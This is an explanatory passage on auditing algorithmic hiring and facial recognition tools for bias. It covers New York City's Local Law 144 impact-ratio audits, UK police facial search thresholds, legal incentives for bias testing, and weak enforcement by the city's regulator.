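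The city's own example of the calculation contains a mistake. The table for race and ethnicity lists 408 Hispanic applicants and 204 selections, for an impact ratio of 0.97. The table that combines sex with race and ethnicity lists only 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections. The 13 missing applicants may not have stated their sex, but 13 people cannot account for 32 missing selections. The second table's figures would give a ratio of 0.84.

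Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score for all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scores above it, called the *scoring rate*. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios in the same way. In the city's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the Hispanic men, 75% score above the median, compared with 25% of the Asian women, whose impact ratio is 0.33. There are only 12 Asian women, so their 25% scoring rate represents just three people.

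### Whose data the auditor uses

The auditor cannot have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the supplier during the audit or have a financial stake in either. Auditors do not need a licence, and the city does not keep a list of approved auditors. A supplier can commission a single audit and share it with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit is done.

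The audit should normally use *historical data*, meaning records of how the tool has treated real applicants, which can come from several employers. An employer can rely on pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

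Pooling helps small employers, who may have too few applicants to calculate anything useful, but it can also hide what happens at one company. Suppose the retailer pools its records with those of other employers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| All together | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

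The retailer can publish 0.96, and nobody reading its website will learn that its own figure is 0.60.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use *test data*, meaning any data not taken from real use of the tool. The city has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any standards for test data. The auditor only has to explain where the test data came from and why the historical data was not enough.

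An employer that does not ask applicants about their race can also end up using test data. The city does not allow auditors to infer race, for example from names and addresses, whereas Colorado's draft rules for life insurers would have required them to infer it. Caution is reasonable because such guesses are often wrong about individuals, but the ban means that an employer with thousands of real applicants may publish an audit that includes none of them.

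### Publication, notice and results that nobody can fail

The employer must publish a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, or link to one elsewhere. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the size, rate and impact ratio of each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for six months after it last uses the tool. It doesn't have to publish the full audit.

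The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess and include instructions for requesting a different selection process or an adjustment for a disability. The rule doesn't require the employer to offer a different process.

The hospital group NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications in a year, objected to the wait in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. It said the delay would make it harder to fill urgently needed nursing posts. The city later explained that a general notice on an employer's website also covers later vacancies, so a hospital has to wait only once.

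Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. US federal agencies use the *four-fifths rule*, under which a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) is generally evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the rule, and the city has confirmed that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.33 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could still use the figure in a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

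### Applicants of unknown race

The calculation leaves out everyone whose sex or race the employer doesn't know. Suppose 400 applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B. The tool selects 200 people from A (50%) and 90 from B (45%), which gives B an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their race, so the audit reports their number but not whether the tool selected them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), worked out how much such people could matter. If x applicants are of unknown race, the true selection rate for group B lies between these limits:

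B selected / (B applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (B selected + x) / (B applicants + x)

The lower limit is group B's ratio if all 100 people belong to B and the tool rejected all of them. B's selection rate would then be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and its ratio would be 0.60. The upper limit is B's ratio if all 100 belong to B and the tool selected all of them. The rate would then be 190 out of 300, or 63.3%, and the ratio would be 1.27. Group A's rate stays at 50% in both cases.

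This assumption is extreme, because people in both groups will probably have left the question blank and the tool will probably have selected some of them and rejected others. Gerchick and colleagues say themselves that it is unlikely to hold. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are divided between groups in the same proportions as everyone else. In this example, about 33 of the 100 would belong to B:

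| Assumption about the 100 applicants | Lowest ratio for B | Highest ratio for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them, as the audit does | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A third belong to B | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| All belong to B | 0.60 | 1.27 |

Even the milder assumption allows a ratio below 0.8, because it still lets the tool reject all 33.

An auditor can narrow the range by checking how many of the 100 people the tool selected. Suppose it selected 48. If all 100 belonged to group B, B's ratio would be exactly 0.92. A range remains, though, because the 52 people rejected might all belong to B and the 48 selected to A, which would give B a ratio of 0.65. That split is improbable, but the auditor can rule it out only by learning more people's race.

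### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when the city began enforcing the law, to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching websites and copying figures from PDFs and web pages. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so the researchers counted 116 separate audits.

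Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the rest had used. In at least one case, the test data was worthless as evidence because the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a ratio close to 1.00, however biased the tool is.

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex. In about two fifths of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured a white group over a non-white one. The others showed no clear pattern.

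An audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools were biased. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants, it has a 13% chance of selecting seven or fewer people from a group of 20, for a ratio of 0.70 or less compared with a group selected at 50%. With five groups of that size, at least one will fall below 0.8 about half the time. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8.

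Missing data also makes the results harder to trust, because the true ratios could be lower than the published ones. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. For audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, the researchers calculated the range of possible ratios. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% under the milder one. Both figures presumably include ratios already below 0.8 as published.

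Neither percentage estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Very small groups inflate the 70%, because a few unknown applicants make almost any ratio possible for them. The 28% may be too low, because the researchers' reading of other studies suggested that people who withhold their race probably differ from those who state it. Still, a published ratio of 0.90 is weak evidence that a tool is fair when the audit has thousands of unknown applicants.

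Some identical results appeared under different employers' names. The researchers thought it likely that audits of HireVue's assessment tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same analyses. The rules on pooling may well have allowed this, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the audit on the company's website concerned JetBlue's own applicants.

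Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. By definition, each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. In most of these, the auditor combined data in a way that meant the comparison group did not always have the highest rate. A reader who compares such an audit with one that follows the definition may draw the wrong conclusion.

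Even so, some companies described their results confidently. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

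### What the calculation leaves out

The required calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that marks down applicants for gaps in their work history might disadvantage people who have been ill, and a timed video game might disadvantage older applicants or those with limited movement in their hands. The required calculation would detect neither effect. Local Law 144 treats the required categories as a minimum, so an auditor may add disability, age or pregnancy. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required categories.

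For tools that give scores, the audit also ignores the employer's own cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, the median is 60, and the employer interviews only people who score above 85:

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 60 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Score above 85 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

The published ratio is 1.00, but women are less than half as likely as men to get an interview. Before the city adopted the rule, Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, warned it that the median test could give a misleading result when scores cluster around two different values, but the city kept the median.

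The ratio does not measure whether a tool chooses good employees. A tool that picked names at random would be useless to an employer but would still have a high ratio. A low ratio may have a lawful explanation if the tool measures a skill that the job requires. To find out whether a gap is justified, an employer would have to compare scores with later job performance, which the city does not require.

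Each audit also leaves out the rest of the hiring process. Suppose an employer uses a CV screener, then an online test, then software that rates video interviews, and each tool passes women at 85% of the men's rate. Each audit reports a ratio of 0.85, which looks acceptable. But the effects multiply, so women get through all three stages at 61% of the men's rate (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The audits also don't show who saw the job advertisement or whom managers chose.

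### The case for a fixed formula

New York City prescribes a specific calculation, so employers know what to do. Neither the Earnest settlement nor the *Bridges* judgment did this. An employer with a table of applicants' sex, race and results could calculate all 23 ratios in a spreadsheet in an hour, so even a small firm should be able to afford the calculation.

A common formula also makes results comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could put 116 audits into one dataset because most contained the same kinds of figures, even though auditors calculated them differently. Nobody could do that with the impact assessments that European deployers will write, because each deployer decides what to measure.

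Researchers use the term *discrimination-hacking* for choosing data or models that give flattering results, much as a scientist might run many analyses and report only the one that worked. New York limits this by requiring auditors to use the impact ratio, so they cannot substitute a more favorable measure. But auditors and employers still have considerable choice over the data, including the time period, the region and whose records to pool, as long as the summary explains what they chose. An employer can use these choices to look for a better result.

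The best argument for the law is that employers published unwelcome results. More than half of the audits contained a ratio that federal agencies would generally treat as evidence of adverse impact, though chance may explain many of these ratios. In Britain, by contrast, outsiders had to use freedom of information law to see the Department for Work and Pensions' analysis of its fraud model.

The formula is too narrow for an audit to prove that a tool is unbiased, but it is still useful because even a minimal comparison can reveal a gap. The rules on data are a more serious weakness, because an employer can comply with them without comparing anything about its own applicants.

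### Proposed repairs

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Three would make audits easier to find and compare: a public repository run by the regulator, a requirement to keep old audits online, and a standard format that computers can read. During the study, employers and auditors often replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence of any change. The other seven concern the audits themselves and what follows from them:

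- Auditors should report selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex, and the range within which each impact ratio could lie.
- They should measure gaps across the whole range of scores, in a way that reflects how employers use the tool, and explain how they combined the data.
- They should cover more groups, including disabled people, older applicants and pregnant women.
- They should have more access to the tool, for example through an interface that lets them run their own tests without seeing the supplier's trade secrets.
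- Published guidelines should govern when an auditor can declare that a tool has passed.
- The employer should name the people responsible for the tool and explain how it responds to the results.
- Employers should have to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, with clear penalties for those that don't.

Reporting on the unknown applicants would take almost no extra work, because the employer already knows whom the tool selected. It would also show which audits leave out most of the people the tool assessed.

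Adding disability to the audit would be much harder. Many applicants will not want to tell an employer about a disability, and disabilities vary so widely that most groups would be too small for a meaningful ratio. A supplier could instead recruit disabled volunteers to try the tool, much as the National Physical Laboratory recruited people to walk past cameras. Legislators should not delay the simpler improvements while this separate test is being designed.

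The most useful change would be to require every employer with enough applicants to publish its own figures, calculated at its own cut-off, alongside any pooled figures. The retailer would then have to publish its own figure of 0.60 beside the pooled 0.96.

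## Deciding what to do with an unfavourable result

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a CCTV still, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database (PND). Forces run about 25,000 of these facial searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Each search can return a list of possible matches, which officers then review. A false positive mainly harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect because her face resembles the one in the picture.

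The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the search software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of the same 401 volunteers as in its tests of live facial recognition, and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures. Here the false positive rate is the share of searches that return a match although the person is not in the database:

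| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives, white people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the combined figure for Black people understates how much worse the software was for Black women. The rates in the PND itself are probably higher at the same threshold, because a database 100 times as large contains many more lookalikes.

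The laboratory also estimated who would appear in the results if the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people they arrest. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests used in the estimate, but they would be 9% of the top-ranked wrong matches at a threshold of 0.70.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

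In its documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The fall in the share of searches returning a match, from 56% to 14%, does not establish that, because the 420 matches lost in every 1,000 searches might have identified 200 offenders or five. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were worthless. But the laboratory used clear photographs, and a correct match from a blurred CCTV picture may get a low score. The police could have counted how many correct matches the higher threshold would have missed in a sample of solved cases.

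The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says the police setting found the correct match in over 99% of the laboratory's searches, which implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells such software, police inspectors found that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. If this figure is comparable with the earlier ones, the police have not gone back to the stricter setting.

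### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says the software is more likely to return wrong matches for some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine a match and find other evidence before acting on it. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

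The inspectors reported in November 2026 that these checks did not always work. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little to corroborate it before acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on the result.

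By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is reassuring only if forces would recognise such an arrest and report it. In January 2026, an MP asked for an estimate of misidentifications caused by the bias, but the minister gave none in her written answer (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, wrote that the lack of evidence of harm was "more by luck than design" (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

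The government was also slow to tell other people. In *Biometrics*, another written answer, Hanson (2025) said that ministers had known of the bias since October 2024 and had the final report in April 2025. The Home Office did not publish it until December. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Hanson replied that the Home Office had briefed the ICO before publication. Both accounts can be true, but a briefing a few days before publication came too late for the regulator to influence the decision on the threshold, which the police had made a year earlier.

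### Five options and their costs

A deployer with a result like this can change the threshold, replace the model, restrict its use, add human review or stop using it.

Raising the threshold is the quickest response. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced Black women's false positive rate from 9.9% to 1.2% but lost 1.6% of the correct matches. Raising it to 0.90 created a different gap, with the software finding the correct match for 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The police could not easily avoid these trade-offs by setting a stricter threshold only for Black women, because treating people differently by race is direct discrimination, which generally cannot be justified under British law.

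Individual forces may not have this option. The Home Office provides the system, and a chief constable sets one threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, as Jones (2026) explained in *Police* in March. Each force still has its own equality duty, and the Court of Appeal said in *Bridges* that a force cannot delegate it. A force that disagrees with the national threshold can restrict its own searches, check them more carefully or stop searching.

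Replacing the model offers the largest improvement but takes time. The Idemia algorithm that the Home Office has bought found every correct match and produced no false positives for any group across a wide range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The government has committed £26 million to the new national system. In December 2025 it expected to start operational testing early in 2026. In March it said testing would start "in the coming months" and had not decided on a rollout. Inspectors were still reporting bias in November. The police will also need to test the new software on poor-quality images, since perfect scores on good ones are weak evidence of how it will perform on a blurred face under a hood.

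A cheaper replacement may already have been available. The Police National Database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020, although the company had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The newer version may not be fair, but testing it would have been an obvious step in 2024.

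Restricting use means accepting the bias only where a match matters most. For example, the police could keep the lower threshold for murders, rapes and missing children, and use 0.85 for shoplifting. Victims of lesser crimes would lose some leads. Searches at the lower threshold would also need better checks, because an innocent person wrongly matched in a murder case would face more serious consequences than one wrongly matched in a theft case.

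The police mainly chose to add review, although the two checks they emphasised were already in place. More review takes officers' time, and reviewers can make the same mistakes as the software, because it is designed to pick out faces that look similar. Telling reviewers that, at some settings, the software is almost 100 times as likely to return a wrong match for a Black woman as for a white woman might make them more careful than only telling them to check carefully.

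Stopping use of the system is the only option that certainly ends the bias, but it also loses every correct match. New South Wales Police in Australia disabled its Cognitec system in February 2025, according to Information Age's *NSW Police switch off Cognitec facial recognition*, but would not say why. The force had not bought an update since 2011. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras for about seven months. When a peer asked about pausing facial recognition in Britain, Hanson (2026), in *Police*, described the safeguards and the inspection but did not assess a pause.

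The police could have set a threshold between the ones that produced the 56% and 14% figures. Using it for most searches, and a lower one for the most serious crimes, would probably have removed much of the bias with a modest loss of useful results while they tested newer software. They could have checked this within weeks.

### What each law requires after a bad result

Laws that make deployers look for bias differ greatly in what they require when deployers find it:

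| Law | Duty after an unfavourable result |
|---|---|
| UK public sector equality duty | Consider the result conscientiously, then decide |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Publish the figures; no minimum ratio |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Suspend the system and report it, if it may endanger fundamental rights |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | None |

Under the British duty, the NPCC's decision to lower the threshold again is easier to defend than what South Wales Police did. The NPCC knew about the bias and weighed it against lost leads, which the duty allows if the weighing is rigorous. If the NPCC counted those leads without asking how many were correct, a claimant could argue that it lacked information it could easily have obtained.

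The ban on indirect discrimination applies separately. A woman whom police investigate after a false match has to show that the threshold put people of her race or sex, including her, at a particular disadvantage. She does not have to prove that anyone failed to look for bias. The police would then have to prove that using the threshold was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Catching offenders is plainly a legitimate aim, so the case would depend on whether a less harmful setting or product would have worked nearly as well, and the laboratory's table would be her best evidence.

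Employers in New York and Denver face the same separate risk of a discrimination claim.

### Why a test can make a deployer worse off

Testing a tool doesn't change whether it discriminates, but it creates a document that a claimant can use. In Britain, the test can also affect the remedy. A county court must consider other remedies before it awards damages for unintentional indirect discrimination. In *J H Walker v Hussain*, a 1996 case about an employer that refused Muslim staff a day off for Eid, an appeal tribunal held that a court could infer intention from an employer's knowledge of the consequences. A deployer that has seen its own test results may therefore find it harder to argue that the effect was unintentional.

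An invented example shows how much this can matter. A US employer thinks there is a 30% chance that its hiring tool is biased. Testing the tool costs $10,000, and repairing a biased one costs $60,000. A successful claim over past decisions would cost $1 million. If the tool is biased, such a claim has a 5% chance of succeeding when nobody has tested the tool, and 10% when a bad result is on file. The employer's expected costs are:

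| | Test | Repair | Claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Test, no legal protection | $10,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 | $58,000 |
| Test, claimants can't use the result | $10,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 | $43,000 |
| Test, complete defence after repair | $10,000 | $18,000 | $0 | $28,000 |

An employer that cares only about money will not test in any of these cases. With a complete defence, testing becomes cheaper than not testing once the chance of a successful claim against an untested tool exceeds about 9%. Legal protection for testers therefore works best alongside a penalty for not testing, such as the one Massachusetts imposed on Earnest.

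### The lending privilege and other safe harbours

US lenders already have some protection. In 1996 Congress created a privilege for *self-tests* under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets the conditions. Neither a regulator nor an applicant can obtain a privileged result or use it to prove a violation of the Act. A lender may also ask applicants about race or sex for such a test, which it generally may not do otherwise.

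The privilege has four important limits:

- The test must create information that the lender could not get from its existing loan and application records. Sending pairs of similar testers of different races to a branch qualifies. Comparing approval rates in the lender's own files does not, even if the lender reorganises the data.
- The test must be voluntary, so Earnest's yearly tests under its settlement would not qualify.
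- If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action.
- The lender loses the privilege if it publishes the result or uses it in its own defence.

The limit on existing records matters most for AI. A lender with 50,000 scored applications can best find a gap by analysing those applications, but the privilege does not cover that analysis. Testing the model on invented applications might qualify because it creates new data, but it would not show how the model treats the lender's real customers.

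Firms outside lending and housing often have a lawyer commission the test, hoping that the ordinary privilege for legal advice will cover it. The privilege may protect the lawyer's analysis, but not the underlying records. This arrangement also encourages firms to keep a result among a few lawyers when the engineers need to see it.

A safe harbour can offer a defence instead of secrecy. In Massachusetts, an employer has a complete defence to a claim under the state's equal pay law if it evaluated its pay practices in good faith within the previous three years and can show reasonable progress in closing unjustified gaps between men and women. Colorado's repealed 2024 AI law contained a comparable defence.

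A complete defence would leave a person whom the tool wrongly rejected with nothing, although she has lost just as much. A narrower defence would be fairer. It could remove fines and punitive damages for decisions made before the test, give the deployer a fixed period to repair the tool, and leave applicants' claims for their actual losses intact. To qualify, the deployer should have to send the result to a regulator. The defence should expire because deployers may otherwise keep using a tool they know is biased, as the police did for at least two years with the PND's software.

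### A duty to look for a less discriminatory alternative

A disparate impact claim under US employment law has three steps. The claimant first shows that a practice disadvantages a group. The employer then shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less harm.

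Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have to search for less discriminatory models themselves. Developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but treat groups differently. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants, and 8.0% of its borrowers default. Another model approves 69% and 60%, and 8.1% default. The second model leads to one more default per 1,000 loans and raises the impact ratio, which is the Black approval rate divided by the white approval rate, from 0.74 to 0.87. A lender that stopped at the first model could honestly say that the model worked well and that it knew of no better one.

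A rejected applicant can hardly find a less discriminatory model herself, because she has neither the data nor the computers to train one. The lender already trains and compares many models, so it can record each one's impact ratio with little extra work. This is a good reason to move the burden of searching from the claimant to the company.

Critics reply that such a search has no natural end, since somebody could always train another model. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas found that a model that looks fairer on the data used to build it may not stay fairer on new applicants. They concluded that the law would have to require a reasonable search instead of the best possible model. They also found that the mathematical limits on searching were fairly weak. A regulator could define a reasonable search by the number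 of models trained or hours of computing used, and require the lender to confirm the improvement on data it had set aside.

People also disagree about how much accuracy a company should give up. One extra default per 1,000 loans seems acceptable, but ten might not be. Many deployers buy a finished model and cannot retrain it, but they can compare products before buying and try different thresholds. Their duty should be limited to those steps, and the developer should be responsible for the rest.

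A more difficult objection is that changing a model because of its racial effects may itself be discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and it didn't have one. But the court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Choosing between models before either has scored a real applicant looks much more like designing a fair test than like throwing out exam results. Replacing a model after seeing who got the jobs is legally riskier, which is another reason to test early.

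### The federal retreat from disparate impact

US regulators used to push companies to look for less discriminatory versions of their models. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises many lenders, reported that its examiners had told some of them to do this for their credit models. That April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, and in December the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money.

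Supporters of this policy argue that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes companies to treat people differently by race, and that the law should punish only intentional discrimination. The first point has some merit, because a company with a bad ratio can always improve it by quietly favouring one group. But a company can instead search for a better ratio among models that apply the same rule to everyone, and a ban on intentional discrimination does not address a model that nobody designed to discriminate.

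For a US company, the retreat lowers the expected cost of not testing and may make acting on a result riskier. In the earlier example, an employer that expects no federal investigation might put the chance of a successful claim at 2% instead of 5%, which reduces the expected cost of not testing to $6,000. It might also worry that a federal agency will treat repairing the tool as discrimination against the group that was ahead. The self-test privilege also loses much of its value, because a lender has less need to hide a gap between groups when only intentional discrimination is unlawful.

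However, the president cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue under it. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest three months after the president's order. A national employer therefore still has reason to test, but that reason now depends more on which states it hires in and on private claimants, who seldom have the data to start a case.

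## Checking whether a real investigation took place

An outsider who wants to know whether an organisation has investigated its software usually has to start with what it has published. In the autumn of 2023, a few months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, 155 students at Cornell University tried this on employers. Each student behaved like a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website, LinkedIn and Indeed for the two documents the law requires, a summary of the bias audit and a notice about the tool. Wright and colleagues, who organised the search, gave the results in *Null Compliance* (2024):

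| | Employers | Audit report found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The figures are probably a little too high for employers of this kind, because the researchers had added companies from an earlier search for audits to the list they sampled. Most of the other employers were listed because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

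### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The researchers declined to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool carries enough weight in the decision, and the employer judges that for itself. As a result, one company may need an audit while another using the same software does not.

When an outsider finds no audit, she can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation the researchers call *null compliance*. The employer may not use the kind of tool the law regulates, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has hidden deep in its website or decided not to publish.

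We cannot calculate the compliance rate without knowing how many employers used a covered tool. South Wales Police had a similar problem because they could not count passers-by. If all 267 employers advertising in New York used such a tool, 14 audits would mean that 5% complied with the duty to publish. If 50 did, the rate would be 28%, and if only those 14 did, it would be 100%.

Asking the employers helped only slightly. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, emailed them on the researchers' behalf and received 26 replies, 23 of which said the law did not apply to them. Two employers supplied audits the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behavior. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered, so even counting the published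 audits does not give the number of covered tools.

Some employers were apparently hiding bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, as one would expect if employers published mainly good results. The researchers could not prove this. They knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, but the employer might have stopped using the tool.

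An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. The researchers put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at $1,500. A discrimination claim could cost much more, and the published audit would help the claimant. The later audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected show that employers don't always hide bad results, but nobody knows how many hide them.

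### The audit of New York City's regulator

A regulator can ask companies questions that students can't. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had questioned companies between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

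According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. One company could account for several of them, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved. They are only potential violations, because the Comptroller's staff were auditing the department, not prosecuting employers.

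The department had chosen the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. Because it checked no companies without published audits, neither the one nor the 17 can be used to estimate how many employers in the city comply.

Even so, the department told the auditors that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. This argument is no better from a regulator than it was from South Wales Police, which had used it about bias.

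The department mainly waited for complaints, and hardly anyone complained. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company's blog post, reports two complaints in two years. By comparison, the department received 2,494 worker protection complaints in 2025 alone, including 525 about protected time off, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics*. Workers know when they have been refused sick leave, but a rejected applicant who finds no audit on the employer's website can't tell whether there should have been one.

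People who wanted to complain might not have got through. According to DLA Piper, the auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's website also lacked clear instructions for complaining about hiring tools.

Lack of expertise was another cause. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". She said the department had received no new resources when the law passed and that it took an "education-first approach". The complaint about the council is fair, because it gave a technical law to an agency that mostly deals with matters such as sick leave and shop refunds. But the city's technology office had helped the department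 write its rules, and the department neither consulted that office about the 32 companies nor used its own enforcement workbook.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to publish clearer instructions, track complaints from start to finish, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

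The refusals matter more than the promises, because a better helpline still depends on calls from people who cannot see the violation. A shortage of money is a good reason not to investigate every employer in New York, but it is a poor reason to ignore leads that somebody else has already found.

Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows it. If the auditors are right, the department could ask large employers that have posted nothing how much weight they give each tool's score. The answers would remove much of the uncertainty that the students could not resolve.

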